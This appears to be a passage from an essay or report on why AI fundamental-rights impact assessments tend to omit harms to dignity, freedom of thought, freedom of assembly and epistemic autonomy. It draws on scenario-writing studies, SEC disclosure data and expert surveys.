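People tend to notice the problems they have learned to look for at work. An engineer will think of errors, and a data protection officer will think of leaks. If that is why assessments leave out other harms, people with different experience should name different harms.

Kieslich and colleagues use a method called scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning to find out what harms people foresee from a technology. They developed it over three published studies, including one on AI in the news and one on personal chatbots. Participants read about what a technology can do, where it fails and how it is developing. Each then writes a story about its future effects, and may also explain the values behind the story or suggest how to prevent the harm. Researchers sort the harms in the stories into themes, which they can count or compare between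 groups. Participants can include ordinary users and members of marginalised groups, as well as developers and professional users.

A story can preserve the steps by which a harm happens. A town council learns very little from "Surveillance: medium risk". It can see several points where it could act in a story about a porter who hears about the cameras, worries that the hospital will find out and stays at home.

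Asking more people also helps, even if they are no more perceptive than the assessors. Suppose one person in 20 would think of the porter's problem. A team of five assessors has a 23% chance of including at least one such person (1 − 0.95⁵), while a group of 60 writers has a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). These figures assume that people think independently, so five colleagues with the same training may well do worse.

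Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that the method has weaknesses. The instructions influence the stories, so participants who read mostly about chatbot errors will probably write about errors. The people most at risk may be unable or unwilling to take part, and organisations usually have to pay those who participate. The stories also produce no standard score, which makes them unattractive to companies that want one.

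A fair test would give lay people and professional assessors the same system and compare the harms they found. *Using Scenario-Writing* argues for the method without making this comparison. The closest evidence is from the parents and jobseekers in FRA's study, who added concerns about dignity but apparently none about freedom of thought or assembly. A council might therefore need to invite protest organisers as well as people who live near the square.

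An assessor's profession alone does not determine which harms they notice. Data protection officers in Catalonia identified a harm to students' dignity, while FRA's rights specialists treated freedom of thought only as a matter of discrimination.

Expertise in autonomy isn't scarce. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 AI risk experts, of whom 127 reported expertise in the loss of human agency and autonomy, compared with 106 for privacy and 100 for unfair discrimination. But few of these experts are likely to be completing the impact assessment for a primary school.

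### Naming the harm is costly

A company might leave out a harm because a written record of it could help someone sue, or oblige the company to redesign a profitable product. Kieslich and colleagues quote a warning that companies may concentrate on the risks that are "least disruptive for their business goals".

A company might also leave out a harm because it is indifferent to harms that only other people bear. Such a company will still record the harms that could damage it most, which are the ones a company will omit if it is trying to conceal something.

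*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and may be liable if they mislead investors. The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents from the three main databases and 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies. They could compare filings from before and after 1,901 of the incidents. They checked whether the company had mentioned that type of risk, using the 24 types in the MIT AI Risk Repository.

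| Type of harm | Incidents | Risk type never disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security attacks | 796 | 33% |
| Mass disinformation or surveillance | 64 | 97% |
| Damage to the information that a society shares | 65 | 100% |
| Concentration of power | 40 | 95% |
| All matched incidents | 1,901 | 50% |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about that type of risk. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but Alphabet did not mention the risk of such a loss of traffic in its filings before or afterwards.

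These results fit the explanation that companies are indifferent to these harms much better than the explanation that they are concealing them. Companies mostly disclose system failures, even though these can lead to recalls and lawsuits, but say almost nothing about harms to the public at large. The risk type was missing for 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups and 78% of those that harmed society.

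Overreliance is the most revealing example because the same type of risk applies to very different products. Tesla tells investors about the risks of its driver-assistance systems, and drivers who trust them too much can crash and sue. Alphabet, Meta and Snap mostly don't disclose the risk of overreliance on their chatbots, whose users may stop checking the answers. But a crash can be expensive for the company and also has a victim who can complain, so this comparison can't show whether the chatbot risk is left out because it costs companies little or because nobody complains.

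Changes in disclosure also suggest that outside pressure matters. Before 2024, companies had failed to disclose the risk type for 85% of incidents involving representational harm, such as discriminatory or toxic content about a group. Since then the figure has been 3%. For disinformation, mass surveillance and the other harms to society in the table, the figure has barely changed, from 99% to 96%. Allmendinger and colleagues think the rise in disclosure mostly reflects a shock that affected companies generally after ChatGPT's release, rather than any single rule.

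The study has several limits:

- The match is generous. Microsoft's sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as covering a chatbot that made things up.
- The categories affect the result. With the repository's 7 broad categories instead of its 24 types, the undisclosed share of harms to society falls from 98% to 58%.
- Many companies are absent. OpenAI, which files nothing with the SEC, is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.
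- The incidents come mostly from news reports, with the usual gaps.
- The researchers saw disclosures but not costs. A company may have said nothing because an incident cost nothing, or because it hid the cost.

Investors read the filings, so a company that leaves out a harm to strangers is doing roughly what the rules ask. Omitting a serious financial risk from a filing can get the company into legal trouble, whereas admitting a harm in a FRIA may do the same. A company could therefore be frank with investors but evasive about rights. To test for concealment, a researcher would have to compare a company's private assessments with the versions it published.

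Public bodies also overlook these harms, so commercial motives can't be the whole explanation. A police force or a state school has no shareholders, though it may still worry about lawsuits and embarrassment.

### Each assessment covers one system

Some harms that look small in each assessment can add up for a person who encounters many systems. Suppose 5% of employers use software that penalises applicants for posting about protests, and someone applies to 40 employers. If the employers choose their software independently, the chance that at least one of the 40 uses it is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, and the average number that do is two.

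The other 38 employers can truthfully report that their software doesn't do this. The two whose software does may each conclude that the effect is minor, since the applicant can apply elsewhere. But the applicant doesn't know which two they are, so the only safe course is to delete the posts before applying to any of the 40. A practice at one employer in 20 can therefore affect almost everyone who looks for work.

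The employers' decisions may not be independent, because many employers buy from the same suppliers. If all 40 used the same product, and there was a 5% chance that it penalised protest posts, the applicant would probably be unaffected. But if the product did penalise them, all 40 employers would mark the applicant down. The average number of employers marking an applicant down is still two, but the harm is now exclusion from work for a few people rather than a nuisance for many. No employer could tell from its own records which situation it was in.

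A provider is better placed than a single employer to find out how widely the feature is used, because it could count how many of its customers have switched it on. Under Article 9 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must assess risks to fundamental rights, and Lasek-Markey and Hogan note that these providers must also pass relevant information to deployers. But a provider wouldn't have data on its competitors' customers, so a regulator would have to combine the counts from different providers.

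If assessments miss these harms because they cover only one system at a time, assessments with a wider scope should find more of them. The 2018 assessment of Facebook in Myanmar provides a little evidence for this, since it found a danger that separate reviews of each algorithm might have missed. However, this explanation can't account for why assessors miss harms that a single system causes on its own, such as giving a child easy books for a year when the child could have managed harder ones.

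### The omission is justified

Assessors may be mostly right to leave these harms out. An assessment has limited space, and its few readers have limited attention, so a harm can be serious and still not belong in it. The case for omission rests on several claims, some much stronger than others.

**The harm is often irrelevant to the system.** A credit-scoring model that uses only payment history has no obvious effect on demonstrations, and none of the systems in FRA's study monitored a public square. But irrelevance can't explain why freedom of thought was missing from the analysis of software that searched asylum hearings for information to pass to the security authorities.

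**The law already bans the practice.** This is a good reason to leave out a harm if the ban covers every way the harm can happen. Lasek-Markey and Hogan say that the ban on inferring political opinions or union membership from biometric data is based partly on freedom of assembly and is also relevant to freedom of thought. But the employer that searches applicants' posts for protests isn't using biometric data, so the ban doesn't protect the applicants.

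**The assessor has counted the harm under another heading.** FRA discussed prisoners' protests under freedom of expression, with little loss. This becomes a problem when the safeguards under the other heading wouldn't prevent the harm. For example, if an employer records its search for applicants' protest posts as a privacy risk and promises to delete the results after six months, applicants still have a reason to stay silent. If the search were assessed under freedom of expression, the assessor would at least have to consider what people avoid posting.

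**Courts and legislatures should decide.** The strongest argument for leaving harms to whole populations out of a deployer's form is that they raise political questions a deployer can't settle, such as whether the police may film marches or how far a country should depend on one AI tutor. But courts need a claimant, and people who stay away from a march because of the filming seldom become one. Lasek-Markey and Hogan expect that, unless someone sues, the market surveillance authority will judge whether the Charter's rights have been properly balanced, but it can't weigh a right that the assessment omits. Legislatures also need information, and a school could reasonably write that its AI tutor raises a national question it can't answer, and pass that on.

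**Long lists leave assessors little time for each right.** A team in the five-hour Dutch pilots would have had less than three minutes for each of the more than one hundred rights and sub-rights on the list, even if it had done nothing else. Longer lists plausibly make assessors worse at finding serious harms, though nobody seems to have tested this. The remedy is for assessors to screen the list first and spend their time on the few rights that remain. Shortening the list in advance also saves time, but it lets someone who has never seen the system decide which rights matter.

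### Do experts think the harms are minor?

A blunter defence is that assessors leave these harms out because they don't matter much. If so, we would expect people who study AI risks to rank these harms near the bottom.

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to choose, from 24 risks, up to three that worried them most over the next five years. If every expert had chosen three at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each risk. Instead, 22.1% chose the combined risk of disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, and 21.6% chose the loss of a shared reality. Only weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and the concentration of power (23.5%) were chosen more often.

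Overreliance ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but only 20th for severity. The researchers suggest that the severity scale may have missed something the experts cared about, or that people may worry more about risks outside their own field. All the experts answered the question about concerns, but they rated severity only for risks they had expertise in. One expert who named overreliance as a top concern wrote that it "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing", which is hard to measure in deaths or dollars.

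The severity scale also covered some rights in more detail than others. It had ten areas of harm, each with its own examples. Privacy and differential treatment each had their own area, but dignity, freedom of thought and freedom of assembly shared one for human and civil rights, although some effects on protest might also fit under democratic norms. Experts therefore had a ready-made scale for rating a biased hiring tool but had to improvise when rating a march that people stayed away from.

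The survey is therefore decent evidence that experts don't regard surveillance or damage to people's shared knowledge as minor. But its surveillance category also includes disinformation and censorship, so some of those votes had nothing to do with protest. It doesn't rank harms to dignity or freedom of thought. The experts may also worry more than most people in their field, since those who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are unlikely to be the least worried.

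### How impacts drift away from harms

Jacob Metcalf and colleagues argued in 2021 that institutions construct "impacts". A harm is something that happens to people, and it becomes an impact when an institution decides how to describe it, who will assess it and who can demand a change. Organisations risk choosing impacts that suit their existing metrics but have little to do with what people suffer.

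The widower's case shows how this could happen. Nobody will tell him why the office refused his claim. The office has no category for that harm, so it records a complaint. Its managers then track the share of complaints that staff answer within ten days. Staff can bring that share to 100% by sending everyone a standard letter on time, but the widower still won't know that the problem was a surname.

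Researchers can also miss harms that are not on the list they work from. The experts' survey and the study of company filings both used the MIT list of 24 risk types, which has no entry for dignity, freedom of thought or freedom of assembly, though it mentions "humiliating or sexual imagery" as an example under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The survey therefore could not have found that experts fear harms to dignity, and the study of filings could not have found that companies fail to disclose them. Anyone who uses these studies to set priorities will leave out the same harms without having decided to.

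A defender of metrics could reply that every assessment has to simplify. The impact ratio is a crude construction, but it lets an outsider check an employer's claim. Metcalf and colleagues don't object to constructing impacts, but they want institutions to keep them as close as possible to the harm and to involve the people affected. Those people are, in a line that Kieslich and colleagues quote, "often the foremost experts" in the harms they encounter.

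Judging from their argument, the explanations also seem to reinforce each other. Legislators choose which rights to mention, form designers turn some of those rights into questions, and organisations hire people who can answer those questions. Adding the word "dignity" to a form would change the questions, but not the legislation or the hiring.

### Which explanation fits which harm

The law is a poor explanation for why assessments leave out dignity, because the Charter puts it first and recital 48 includes it. The assessors' background fits better, since parents and jobseekers without legal training raised concerns about dignity, while the practitioners who ran the systems did not. Incident databases contain many sexual images but few cases of people who could not get a hearing from an automated system, because being denied a hearing leaves no distinct event to record.

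**Freedom of thought** is left out mainly because assessors know too little about the right. Its absence from Recital 48 can't be the deciding reason, since practitioners also ignored rights that are on the list. Stronger evidence comes from the specialists who did name freedom of thought. They described only discrimination, so an assessor who copied them would believe the subject was covered.

Some assessments are right to leave out **freedom of assembly**, because many systems have nothing to do with gathering or organising. For police cameras, the best explanation for the omission is that there is no complainant, and without a way to measure the harm, it is hard for an assessment to do much more than name it. When many employers each look at applicants' posts, the harm is missed because each assessment covers only one employer.

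Impact assessments may leave out the loss of **epistemic autonomy** for several reasons. No Charter article names epistemic autonomy, its loss seldom produces a specific event, and one school or company cannot see a harm spread across a whole population. Business incentives also look more important for this harm than for the others, because a chatbot company loses little when contented users stop checking its answers. The claim that the harm is minor has the least support here, at least among the experts who study it.
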